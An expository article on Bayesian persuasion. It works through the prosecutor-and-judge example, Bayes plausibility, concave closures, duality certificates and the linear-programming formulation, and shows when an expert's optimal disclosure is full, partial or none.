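# Bayesian persuasion: which information an informed expert should commit to reveal

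## What the model assumes: an expert, a decision-maker and a binding disclosure rule

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, the expert, can influence another, the decision-maker, by choosing what she will learn. The decision-maker has to act without knowing some fact that matters to both of them. The expert announces in advance a binding rule for what it will reveal about that fact. The decision-maker knows the rule and understands that the expert chose it for its own ends. She draws the correct inference from whatever she sees, then does what is best for herself. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its name and standard form.

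The survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists incentives (payments, threats), technology (making an action easier to carry out) and information as ways to change what people do. Bayesian persuasion studies information only. Surprisingly, information alone can greatly change what a fully rational person does, even when she knows exactly how the expert is trying to influence her.

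### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model with a courtroom example in which a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The *state* is the unknown fact that matters to the decision, drawn from a list fixed in advance. Here the state is either guilt or innocence. Before anyone gathers evidence, the judge and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. This starting probability is the *prior*.

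Each party also has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every combination of action and state, and tries to maximize that number on average. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He is *misaligned*, meaning that his utility function differs from hers. Both want the guilty convicted, but only the judge wants the innocent acquitted.

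The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. He chooses before he knows the results, and the law obliges him to report them in full. The model represents an investigation as a *disclosure rule*, which gives the probability of each *message* in each state. Economists also call this rule a signal, an experiment or an information structure. With two messages, "guilty" and "innocent", a rule is defined by two numbers: p, the probability that a guilty defendant produces the message "guilty", and q, the probability that an innocent one does. A perfect DNA test has p = 1 and q = 0. A coin toss has p = q = 1/2, so it provides no evidence of guilt or innocence.

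Events then run in this order:

1. The prosecutor chooses a disclosure rule.
2. The judge sees which rule he chose.
3. Chance draws the state, which is "guilty" with probability 0.3.
4. Chance draws the message, using the probabilities that the rule gives for that state.
5. The judge sees the message.
6. The judge convicts or acquits.

The prosecutor chooses the investigation before chance determines the state, so he cannot tailor it to this defendant. The judge knows how much weight to give each message because she sees which investigation he chose.

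She works out that weight with Bayes' rule, which turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability she gives to guilt after the message. The posterior is the probability that the defendant is guilty and produces the message, divided by the total probability of the message:

Pr(guilty | "guilty") = 0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7q)

With p = 1 and q = 0.2, for example, the message "guilty" raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. Her expected payoff is the probability that the defendant is guilty if she convicts, and the probability that he is innocent if she acquits, so she convicts when the posterior is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers. Theorists still follow this convention, as *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) does.

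The general model has the same parts. There is a finite list of states ω with a prior μ₀(ω); the decision-maker's utility u(a, ω) and the expert's utility v(a, ω) both depend on her action a and on the state. A disclosure rule π(s | ω) gives the probability of message s in state ω, and the posterior after s is

μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′),

where the sum runs over all the states ω′. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected u at that posterior. The expert, foreseeing this, picks the rule with the highest expected v.

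### How the prosecutor reaches 60%

If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge puts each defendant's probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits all 100. If his investigation removes all doubt, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. But he can get 60 convictions, even though the judge is rational and only 30 defendants are guilty.

The prosecutor sets p = 1, because raising the chance that a guilty defendant produces the message "guilty" makes the message both more frequent and more convincing. Raising q, the chance that an innocent defendant produces it, can add convictions but makes the message less convincing. The judge convicts only if the posterior, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q), is at least 0.5, so q can be at most 3/7. At q = 3/7, all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones produce "guilty". Half of this group of 60 is guilty, so the judge convicts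 them all. At q = 1/2, the group would contain 30 guilty and 35 innocent defendants, the posterior would fall to about 0.46, and she would convict nobody.

| Disclosure rule | Possible posteriors of guilt | Judge convicts | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.3 | 0% | 70% |
| Full information (p = 1, q = 0) | 0 or 1 | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best rule (p = 1, q = 3/7) | 0 or 0.5 | 60% | 70% |

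Under the prosecutor's best rule, the judge rightly convicts 30 people in every 100, rightly acquits 40 and wrongly convicts 30, so she is right 70 times. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. The investigation changes her mistakes from leaving 30 guilty people at liberty to imprisoning 30 innocent ones. Because her utility function counts the two mistakes alike, she gains nothing and the prosecutor gets the whole benefit. As q rises from 0 to 3/7, each percentage point he adds to the conviction rate takes a point off her accuracy.

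The judge has not been fooled, though, because when she sees "guilty" she correctly believes that the chance of guilt is one half. Bayes' rule also limits what the prosecutor can do. Her posterior is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, which averages to the prior: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A set of posteriors is called *Bayes-plausible* if it averages to the prior when each posterior is weighted by how often it occurs. No rule can make the judge more suspicious on average, so the prosecutor can only decide how her suspicion is spread over the cases. He loses no convictions by convincing her that 40 of every 100 defendants are certainly innocent, since she would have acquitted them anyway, and this lets him raise her belief in the guilt of the other 60 to one half, the point at which she convicts.

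The result depends little on the assumption that the judge convicts when her belief in guilt is exactly 0.5. A prosecutor who did not trust her to break ties his way could set q at 0.42. The message "guilty" would then put her belief at about 0.505, so she would strictly prefer to convict, and he would still win 59.4% of the time.

### Seven assumptions

The 60% depends on all of the following.

1. *A fixed list of states.* The defendant is guilty or innocent, and no investigation turns up a possibility that neither party had considered.
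2. *A shared prior.* If the judge in fact started at 0.2, the message "guilty" under the 3/7 rule would bring her only to about 0.37, and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) reworks the example for an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the prior.
3. *Known utilities.* A judge who thought wrongful convictions worse than wrongful acquittals might want a posterior of 0.6 before convicting. The 3/7 rule would then win no convictions at all. A prosecutor who knew about her scruple would lower q to 2/7 and win 50%.
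4. *Commitment.* The disclosure rule announced before the state was known binds the prosecutor afterwards.
5. *Truthful messages.* The judge receives the message that the rule produced. The prosecutor can neither alter it nor hold it back.
6. *A Bayesian decision-maker.* The judge updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility.
7. *Influence through information alone.* The prosecutor cannot pay the judge or change her payoffs in any other way.

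The expert in this model is truthful in the narrow sense that it never misstates a result. Thirty innocent people produce the message "guilty", but none of those messages is a lie, because under the disclosure rule "guilty" means only that the defendant belongs to a group of whom half are guilty. The expert gains by arranging for results to be less informative than they could have been.

The model differs from older theories of communication by assuming that the expert commits to a disclosure rule. In *cheap talk*, the expert can say anything without penalty; in *verifiable disclosure*, the expert may stay silent but cannot state a falsehood. A prosecutor would want to break his own rule when he knows the defendant is innocent, because he would rather send "guilty" every time than three times in seven. If the judge thought he could do that, the message would no longer be persuasive.

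Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption that the disclosure rule is binding with cases in which something outside the model enforces it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the unfavourable evidence. Leading medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone. When a soft-drink maker runs a public taste test, the audience sees both the test and the result. In *Optimal Information Disclosure*, Rayo and Segal (2009) appeal to reputation to justify the assumption for online platforms, because a platform that overstates how relevant its advertisements are will win clicks today but lose its users' trust later.

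Kamenica argues that the model still holds if a prosecutor can order another test when he dislikes the first result, because any such plan ("if the fingerprints are inconclusive, try DNA") is itself a disclosure rule he could have chosen at the start. Under the best rule he would not want another test anyway. An "innocent" result leaves nothing to learn, and once a "guilty" result has persuaded the judge to convict, more evidence could only endanger the conviction. Evidence he did not order is a harder problem. If an unexpected witness clears the defendant, *Brady* obliges the prosecutor to disclose the testimony, and Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that their example needs him to control everything the court will learn.

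The expert may already know the state when it chooses the rule. In Kamenica's example, a school knows every student's ability and publishes a grading policy. Employers know the policy and how ability is distributed among the students, but not the ability of any one graduate. If 30% of the students are strong and employers hire anyone with at least a 50% chance of being strong, the school can get 60% of the class hired by giving its top grade to all the strong students and 3/7 of the others. The model requires the school to make the policy public and not make exceptions for individual students.

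Ten years after the original article, Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, named the assumptions they thought most doubtful in practice. They found it implausible that individual voters or consumers share a prior and update as Bayesians. They also questioned the expert's freedom to choose any rule. A prosecutor can pick among existing forensic tests but may be unable to design a new one, and there may be no test that implicates exactly 3/7 of the innocent. Deliberate randomising is even harder to police, because an inspector who sees a single "guilty" may be unable to tell whether chance or the prosecutor produced it.

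### Where the model came from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion predates the name. In 1964 Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, began work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who took part, described the project in *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart 2006). Neither side knew how many weapons the other held, and the talks had many rounds, so an American proposal in one round might reveal something the Soviet side could use in the next. Aumann and Michael Maschler, later joined by Richard Stearns, studied the problem in reports written between 1966 and 1968. In their model, two players play the same game repeatedly, and only one of them knows which game it is. Aumann summarized the lesson as "you cannot use information without revealing it".

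The reports circulated in bootlegged copies until MIT Press published them in 1995. Sorin's review of the book in *Reviews and Comments* highlights the step that Bayesian persuasion later relied on. By letting his moves depend on what he knows, the informed player can lead his opponent to any posteriors that average back to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that this very different setting yields the same problem because the players care only about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. The informed player's early moves don't affect that average, so they serve purely as messages.

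For decades this work stayed within the theory of repeated games. Then, in *A Theory of Influence* (2005), which became their 2007 article *Influence through ignorance*, Brocas and Carrillo studied a leader who has no private information. Everyone learns the evidence when he does, and he can only decide when to stop gathering it. They showed that he benefits from this power alone. Their standard example is a committee chair who calls the vote while the discussion happens to lean his way. Rayo and Segal (2010) let an advertising platform choose how much to tell users about each advertisement, and found that it usually profits by pooling very relevant advertisements ("baits") with less relevant but more lucrative ones ("switches").

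Kamenica and Gentzkow circulated their paper in 2009 and published it two years later. Brocas and Carrillo's leader could only draw more or fewer pieces of evidence of one fixed kind, but Kamenica and Gentzkow let the expert choose any disclosure rule, for any prior and any pair of utility functions. Kamenica later pointed out that the problem is easier to solve with this much larger set of rules, because the concave closure, a geometric method devised by Aumann and Maschler, works only when every rule is available.

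## Theory: how the best disclosure rule is found

The prosecutor's problem was simple enough to solve by reasoning about two numbers, p and q, but most problems are larger. With ten states and ten messages, a disclosure rule consists of a hundred probabilities, and changing one of them can change both how often a message occurs and what the decision-maker does when she sees it. Economists make the search manageable in two ways. They can choose the decision-maker's posteriors first and then find a rule that produces them, or they can treat each message as a recommended action and solve a linear program.

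### Choosing posteriors instead of rules

The first method uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof that some disclosure rule produces a given set of posteriors if and only if the set is Bayes-plausible. The expert can therefore search over these sets without overlooking any rule.

To see that every rule leads to Bayes-plausible posteriors, take any rule π and write τₛ for the total probability of message s, which is the sum of π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) over all states ω. By Bayes' rule the posterior μₛ(ω) is π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) divided by τₛ. Multiplying both sides by τₛ gives

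τₛ μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω).

Now add up over the messages. In every state the rule sends some message, so the probabilities π(s | ω) sum to 1, which leaves

Σₛ τₛ μₛ(ω) = μ₀(ω).

This is the condition for Bayes plausibility.

For the converse, start with any posteriors μₛ and weights τₛ that satisfy this last equation, and define

π(s | ω) = τₛ μₛ(ω) / μ₀(ω).

Here we assume that every state has positive prior probability, since any state with zero prior probability can be dropped. These numbers are nonnegative and, in each state, sum to μ₀(ω)/μ₀(ω) = 1, so they form a disclosure rule. Under this rule, message s has total probability τₛ, and Bayes' rule gives τₛ μₛ(ω)/τₛ = μₛ(ω), the intended posterior.

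Suppose the prosecutor wants the judge to hold the posteriors 0 and 0.5, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula, his rule must produce the message that leads to 0.5 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty, and with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. This is the same rule that won him convictions in 60% of cases.

The prosecutor can also choose any other pair of posteriors, l and h, with l below 0.3 and h above it. Bayes plausibility then fixes the weight on h at (0.3 − l)/(h − l). The judge convicts at h only if h is at least 0.5, and in that case the weight on h is the conviction rate. This weight falls as either h or l rises, so the prosecutor sets both as low as possible, at h = 0.5 and l = 0. This is the best rule with two messages, but it remains to show that adding more messages would not help him.

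### The value function and its concave closure

The *expert's value function* gives the expert's expected payoff when the decision-maker holds a given belief and acts on it. If a*(μ) is the action she takes at belief μ, the function is

v̂(μ) = Σ μ(ω) v(a*(μ), ω),

where the sum runs over the states. The belief enters twice, because it determines her action and also serves as the probability of each state in the expert's own calculation. Kamenica explains why the expert may use her belief in this way. A Bayesian who starts from the right prior is well calibrated, so among all the cases in which the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, half the defendants really are guilty.

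The expert now chooses posteriors and weights to maximize Σ τₛ v̂(μₛ), subject only to Bayes plausibility. The decision-maker's action at each belief no longer depends on the rule, since v̂ already accounts for that action.

For the prosecutor, the graph of v̂ plots his payoff against the judge's belief in guilt, which ranges from 0 to 1. The graph is a single step, with height 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and height 1 from 0.5 upward. The height at exactly 0.5 is 1 because the judge is assumed to break ties in the prosecutor's favour. Without that assumption there would be no best rule, because for every rule there would be a slightly better one.

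A rule with two posteriors corresponds to a straight segment joining two points of this graph, and the expert's payoff is the height of the segment at the prior. Under full information, the segment runs from the point at belief 0 to the point at belief 1, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3. The segment from belief 0 to the top of the step, at belief 0.5, is steeper and has a height of 0.6 at the prior. A rule with more messages averages more than two points of the graph. All such averages fill a region whose upper edge is the *concave closure* of v̂, the lowest concave function lying on or above it. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. The expert's maximum payoff is the height of the concave closure at the prior.

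The prosecutor's concave closure is 2μ for beliefs up to 0.5, and 1 for higher beliefs. At the prior of 0.3 it is 0.6, while v̂ is 0, so he wins 60% of cases with persuasion and none without it. The same graph shows the most he can win at every other prior. He could win 20% of cases if 10% of defendants were guilty, and 90% if 45% were. At priors of 0.5 or more, the judge convicts without any evidence, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from persuasion.

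In the picture, the ends of the segment that forms the closure above the prior are the posteriors that the best rule produces, and the formula for π converts them into that rule. The expert never needs more messages than the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller, so the prosecutor doesn't need a third message. The next section covers how the amount an expert reveals depends on where the expert's value function curves upwards or downwards.

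### Certifying that no rule does better

A drawing can mislead, and with many states there is no drawing, so it helps to have a proof of optimality that anyone can check. In the prosecutor's case the line 2μ provides one. Below 0.5 the value function is 0 and the line is at least 0. From 0.5 upwards the value function is 1 and the line is at least 1. The line therefore never falls below the value function, and for any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors, however many there are,

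Σ τₛ v̂(μₛ) ≤ Σ τₛ 2μₛ = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

No rule can beat 0.6. The rule with posteriors 0 and 0.5 attains it because the line touches the value function at those two beliefs. The line touches it nowhere else, so a rule that ever leads the judge to a different belief must do worse.

The gap between the line and the value function also measures how much worse a rule does than the best one. Full information leads to a posterior of 1 with probability 0.3. At that posterior, the line is at 2 and the payoff is 1, so the prosecutor loses 0.3 × (2 − 1) = 0.3 compared with his best rule. The loss arises because full information gives the judge stronger proof of guilt than a conviction requires.

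With more than two states, the certificate consists of one number per state, p(ω), which economists interpret as a price. The prices must satisfy Σ μ(ω) p(ω) ≥ v̂(μ) at every belief μ. By the same argument as above, no rule can then earn more than Σ μ₀(ω) p(ω). Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, introduced the comparison with a market in which the expert is a consumer who buys posteriors at given prices and pays with the prior. They used it to verify that a proposed rule is optimal.

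Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, compare the expert to a producer. The states are raw materials, the prior is the producer's stock of them, and each posterior is a recipe that uses the materials in fixed proportions and earns v̂(μ). A wholesaler wants to buy the whole stock and must name a price for each material. The producer will sell only if no recipe earns more than the wholesaler would pay for its materials. The lowest offer the producer will accept for the stock equals the most the producer could earn by using it, a kind of equality that mathematicians call *duality*.

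In the prosecutor's case, the line 2μ assigns a value of 2 to a guilty defendant and 0 to an innocent one. A guilty defendant is worth two convictions, his own and that of an innocent person whom the investigation groups with him. An additional innocent defendant is worth nothing because the prosecutor already has more than he can use. A group with a posterior of 0.5 has a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1 per defendant, which equals the prosecutor's payoff of 1 from a conviction. A group with a posterior of 1 has a value of 2 per defendant, but the payoff is still 1.

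Such prices always exist when there are finitely many states and each has a positive prior probability, because at any point inside its domain, a concave function of finitely many variables has a flat surface that touches it there and lies nowhere below it. With infinitely many states, the touching surface may have to be vertical, like the tangent to √x at x = 0, in which case no finite prices work. Dworczak and Martini had allowed a separate price for each belief. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that one price per state is enough, and that suitable prices exist, whenever the value function is Lipschitz, which means that a small change in belief changes the payoff by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The prosecutor's value function jumps, so it fails this condition, but he doesn't need it because there are only two states.

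*Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2019) applies the same technique to an expert who can also make payments, which the basic model rules out.

### A linear program over recommended actions

The second method does without posteriors. Each message is now the name of an action, and the rule gives π(a | ω), the probability of recommending action a in state ω. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write out the expert's problem in this form:

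- maximize Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω), summed over all states and actions,
- subject to Σₐ π(a | ω) = 1 in every state, with no probability negative,
- and, for every recommended action a and every alternative b, Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0, summed over the states.

The last condition, the *obedience constraint*, requires that a decision-maker who receives the recommendation a do at least as well by taking a as by taking b. She compares the two actions using her posterior, a fraction whose denominator is the total probability of the recommendation. Multiplying both sides of the comparison by that probability removes the fraction without changing which action is better. The problem is then linear in the unknown probabilities, so standard software can solve it.

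For the prosecutor, let p and q be the probabilities of recommending conviction when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. The program is to maximize 0.3p + 0.7q with both numbers between 0 and 1. A judge who hears "convict" gains 1 by obeying if the defendant is guilty and loses 1 if he is innocent, so she obeys when 0.3p ≥ 0.7q. She obeys "acquit" when 0.7(1 − q) ≥ 0.3(1 − p), which holds automatically whenever the first constraint does. Replacing 0.7q by the larger 0.3p gives

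0.3p + 0.7q ≤ 0.6p ≤ 0.6,

with equality only at p = 1 and q = 3/7. The answer matches the picture.

The pairs (p, q) that satisfy the constraints form a triangle, and a linear program always has a solution at a corner. The corners are the three rules compared earlier: no information (p = q = 0), full information (p = 1, q = 0) and the prosecutor's best rule.

It is enough to consider rules that only recommend an action, even though a real investigation might produce fingerprints, testimony and bank records. Under any rule, the expert can replace all the messages that would lead the decision-maker to choose action a with the single message "a". She then knows only that one of the original messages occurred. Since a was at least as good as any alternative after each of them, it is at least as good on average over all of them, and she follows the recommendation. She learns less, but in every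 state she takes each action exactly as often as before, so neither party's expected payoff changes.

With several decision-makers who care about each other's actions, recommendations still suffice, Kamenica notes, if the expert can send each person a private message and if the group settles into the pattern of behaviour the expert prefers when more than one is possible. If the expert must guard against the worst pattern, recommendations may no longer be enough. The method based on posteriors is harder to extend, because a person's belief about the state may no longer determine what she does. In an auction, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, a bidder with a given belief about the object may bid differently if she thinks her rivals are well informed. In *The Persuasion Duality*, an earlier draft of their article, Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019) similarly say that working with posteriors is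 simpler because it avoids the obedience constraints, but that the program with those constraints extends more easily to several decision-makers, or to one with private information.

The program also connects persuasion to a prediction problem that involves no expert. An outsider knows the judge's prior and utility function but not what evidence she will see, and wants to predict her verdicts. Bergemann and Morris call any pattern of actions and states that could arise under some information a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. As *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) recounts, they showed that a linear program finds such patterns, and its constraints are the obedience constraints. For the judge, the patterns are the points of the triangle. Whatever the evidence, she will convict at most 60% of defendants and reach the right verdict at least 70% of the time. Kamenica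 describes the relation between the two literatures this way: an expert who designs a disclosure rule chooses its favorite point in this set.

### When there are too many states to draw

To draw the concave closure, the expert needs to know its value function at every belief and have enough dimensions to plot it. With two states, one number describes a belief, so the graph fits on a page. With three, beliefs fill a triangle, the value function is a surface above it, and the closure is the lowest concave surface that never falls below the value function. With four, the graph would need four dimensions. The theorem about the concave closure still holds and still yields general facts about the best rule, but nobody can read the rule off a graph.

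The linear program requires finite lists of states and actions and both utility functions, but no graph. In a nine-state example from Dughmi and Xu, an investor must buy one of two stocks. Each stock is independently of low, medium or high type with equal probability, with short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1 (say 1.1) and 2, respectively. The investor cares only about short-term returns, while her adviser cares only about long-term returns, which are 1 for a medium stock and 0 for the other types.

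If the adviser reveals both types, the investor buys a high stock whenever there is one, so she gets a medium stock in only three of the nine equally likely states. Revealing nothing gives the same one-third chance. The adviser's best rule is to recommend the medium stock when exactly one of the two is medium, and otherwise to recommend one at random. The investor follows the recommendation because she expects about 1.06 from the recommended stock and 1.01 from the other. She then gets a medium stock in all five states where one exists, so no rule could do better. A graph of this problem would need eight dimensions for the beliefs and a ninth for the payoff, while the program has 18 unknowns.

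The program grows quickly, though. With ten stocks of three possible types, there are 59,049 states and 590,490 unknown probabilities. A later section discusses ways to deal with this size. Sometimes the structure of the problem allows a smaller program. Vohra, Toikka and Vohra (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion: Reduced form approach*, study a decision-maker who wants her action to be as close as possible to a numerical state and an expert who cares only about her action. They rewrite the program with one unknown per action, the total probability that she takes it, so the number of unknowns no longer depends on the number of states.

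The problem can also be graphed when there are many states, if the expert's payoff depends only on the decision-maker's average estimate of a numerical state. The expert can then plot its payoff against that one number, but the concave closure of this graph may overstate what the expert can obtain. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a case in which the state is −1, 0 or 1 and the expert's payoff is the square of the decision-maker's estimate. The closure has height 1 everywhere, but the expert cannot obtain 1 if the state is sometimes 0. To do so, it would need her estimate to be always −1 or 1, and her estimate cannot be either when she thinks the state might be 0. If the three states are equally likely, the most the expert can get is 2/3.

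The certificate for such problems is a convex function of the estimate, rather than a straight line, that never falls below the expert's payoff. The average of a convex function over her estimates is never higher than its average over the states, so its average over the prior is an upper bound on the expert's average payoff under any rule. In the example, the square is itself convex, so it can serve as the certificate, and the bound is its average over −1, 0 and 1, which is 2/3.

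## Theory: when the expert reveals everything, nothing or part

How much the expert should reveal depends on the shape of the expert's value function. A function is *convex* if a line segment joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and *concave* if the segment never passes above it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the expert does best with full disclosure when the value function is convex and with no disclosure when it is concave. Other shapes usually lead to partial disclosure, as the prosecutor's step function does.

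When the expert splits the receiver's belief μ into two beliefs that average to μ, its expected payoff moves from the graph of its payoff function to the segment joining the two new points on that graph. If the function is convex, the segment is at least as high as the graph, so the expert never loses by revealing more and can keep splitting beliefs until the receiver knows the state. If the function is concave, no split helps, so the expert may as well reveal nothing. If the function is linear, it is both convex and concave, so every disclosure rule earns the same expected payoff.

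For example, suppose the state ω is either 0 or 1, with a prior probability of 0.3 that it is 1. The decision-maker picks a number a between 0 and 1 and wants it to be close to the state, with utility −(a − ω)². Her best action equals her belief, the probability she gives to state 1. The table compares three experts who care only about a.

| Expert's payoff | No disclosure | Full disclosure | Best rule |
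|---|---|---|---|
| a² (convex) | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30, full disclosure |
| √a (concave) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55, no disclosure |
| 1 if a ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60, posteriors 0 and 0.5 |

Full disclosure earns 0.30 in every row because each payoff is 0 at action 0 and 1 at action 1. Compared with revealing nothing, the expert with payoff a² gains 0.91 when the decision-maker learns that the state is 1 and loses 0.09 when she learns that it is 0. Full disclosure is better for this expert because 0.3 × 0.91 is more than 0.7 × 0.09. With payoff √a, the gain is 0.45 and the loss is 0.55, so the expert reveals nothing. The third expert faces the same problem as the prosecutor.

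All three experts want a high action, so that preference alone does not determine how much an expert should reveal. An expert whose payoff equals a also wants a high action but is indifferent between all rules, because the receiver's beliefs, and therefore her actions, average 0.3 under every rule.

### How the two utility functions produce the curvature

In the table, the curvature came from the expert's tastes, but it can also come from the decision-maker's. Suppose a manager's payoff equals an employee's effort a, so the manager wants her to work as hard as possible. The effort earns her a if the project is sound (state 1) and nothing otherwise, and it has a cost. If the cost is a²/2, she sets her effort equal to the probability she assigns to the project being sound, and the manager is indifferent between all rules.

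If the cost is a³/3, the first units of effort cost almost nothing, so she works fairly hard even when she has little hope. Her effort is √μ, and the manager should tell her nothing. If the cost is (2/3)a^(3/2), the marginal cost rises steeply at first and more gently later. Her effort is μ², which stays low until she is confident, and the manager should tell her everything. If she must work full time or not at all, and full-time work costs her 0.5, the manager faces the prosecutor's problem. The manager's utility function is the same in all four cases.

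The expert may also care about the state. If it has the same utility function as the decision-maker, its value function is the highest of several straight lines (or flat surfaces, with more than two states), one for each action. This makes the value function convex, so full disclosure is best. If the two utility functions are exact opposites, the value function is concave, and the expert should reveal nothing.

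Kamenica and Gentzkow study the cases in between with a lobbyist who pays for research to influence a politician. The politician wants her policy a to match the socially best policy ω, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist wants it to match αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed policy above 1 that the industry favours and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the lobbyist's ideal follows the facts. The politician sets her policy equal to her estimate m of ω. Working out the lobbyist's expected payoff gives

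v̂(μ) = (2α − 1)m² + terms that are linear in her belief.

The linear terms have the same average under every rule because her beliefs average to the prior, so the best rule depends only on the sign of 2α − 1. The lobbyist should pay for a study that settles the question if α is above 1/2, and for no study if it is below.

Suppose the state ω is 1 with prior probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and let ω* = 2. With α = 0.8, the lobbyist's ideal policies in states 0 and 1 are 0.4 and 1.2. His expected loss is 0.124 if the politician learns the state and 0.25 if she doesn't. With α = 0.2, his ideal policies are 1.6 and 1.8. He wants a high policy almost regardless of the state, and a study that reveals the state to her raises his expected loss from 1.858 to 1.984.

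The industry's favourite policy ω* does not affect which disclosure rule the lobbyist chooses. An extreme ω* adds heavily to his losses, but it adds the same amount under every rule, because a study cannot change the politician's average policy, only how closely her policy follows the state. So two parties can disagree widely about the right level of a policy and still agree that she should have all the facts.

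Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this all-or-nothing answer fits real research badly, since industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. To explain this, they suggest that the people these studies target are not fully rational, that lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or that the payoffs differ from those in the example.

### When the expert gains, and what its best rule looks like

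With many states, the expert may be unable to check the curvature everywhere, so Kamenica and Gentzkow also give conditions based on what the two parties want. The decision-maker's *default action* is the one she takes at the prior. Persuasion can help only if there is some belief that the expert, if it held that belief privately, would rather share with her than let her take the default action. For example, a prosecutor who privately learned that the defendant was guilty would want to share this. If no such belief exists, every message leads to an action that the expert likes no better than the default, so it gains nothing by revealing information.

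This condition is not sufficient. The expert with payoff √a would share proof that the state is 1, but does best by revealing nothing. Any rule that sometimes brings good news must sometimes bring bad news, and this decision-maker lowers her action after even slightly bad news. The judge, by contrast, acquits at a belief of either 0.3 or 0.29, so slightly bad news does not hurt the prosecutor. A rule with posteriors 0.29 and 0.5 already gets him convictions in 4.8% of cases.

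The expert therefore always gains if there is some belief it would share with the decision-maker and she prefers her default action by a clear margin at the prior. With a finite list of actions, she lacks this margin only at exceptional priors where two actions tie. The argument still works when the expert cares about the state, because its payoff from a fixed action is linear in the belief, so slightly bad news does not lower that payoff on average. The gain may be tiny if the decision-maker has many closely spaced actions.

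Kamenica and Gentzkow also generalize two features of the prosecutor's rule. The judge is certain the defendant is innocent when she acquits, and she is indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts.

The first feature of a best rule is that a decision-maker takes the *worst action*, the one the expert likes least in every state, only when she is certain that it is right for her. If the judge sometimes acquitted a guilty defendant, the prosecutor could do better by revealing the guilt in those cases. This would win more convictions without changing what the judge does after any other message.

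The second feature comes from diluting a message, as the prosecutor does when he adds innocent defendants to the "guilty" group until the judge is indifferent. The feature holds for any belief that leaves every state possible, and for any belief that leads to the best action the expert can hope for, except in special cases where the expert is exactly indifferent.

The investor in Dughmi and Xu's two-stock example strictly prefers the recommended stock. The theorem doesn't cover this case because her belief rules out some states. Her adviser also has no reason to make the recommendation less informative, because she already buys a medium stock whenever one exists.

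### When only the average estimate matters

Kamenica and Gentzkow use a firm that decides how customers may try its product as an example of the case in which only the decision-maker's average estimate matters. The state is how well the product suits a particular customer. Suppose it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and she buys if her estimate of it is at least 0.7. With no trial, her estimate is 0.5 and she doesn't buy. With a trial that reveals everything, she buys 30% of the time.

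The firm does best with a trial that reveals only whether the match is above 0.4. Matches between 0.4 and 1 average exactly 0.7, so the customer buys whenever she hears "above", which is 60% of the time. No trial can do better, because buyers must have an average match of at least 0.7, and any group larger than 60% of customers would average less, even if it consisted of the best-matched ones. The rule has both features described above, since customers who decline are sure the product is not for them and customers who buy are only just willing to. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare the firm to a car salesman who tells some people not to buy a certain car, and so gains credibility with the rest.

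The concave closure of the firm's payoff, drawn over the customer's estimate, overstates what the firm can achieve, as it did in the earlier example with the states −1, 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 below an estimate of 0.7 and 1 from 0.7 up, so the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at estimate 0 to 1 at estimate 0.7. At the prior average of 0.5, its height is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. To achieve this, the firm would need 29% of customers to have an estimate of exactly 0 and the rest to have an estimate of 0.7. But a customer's estimate can be exactly 0 only if the match is certain to be 0, and almost no customer has such a match. Customers who decline under the best trial have matches spread between 0 and 0.4, with an average of 0.2. Because the average over all customers must still be 0.5, the group that buys has to be smaller than 71%.

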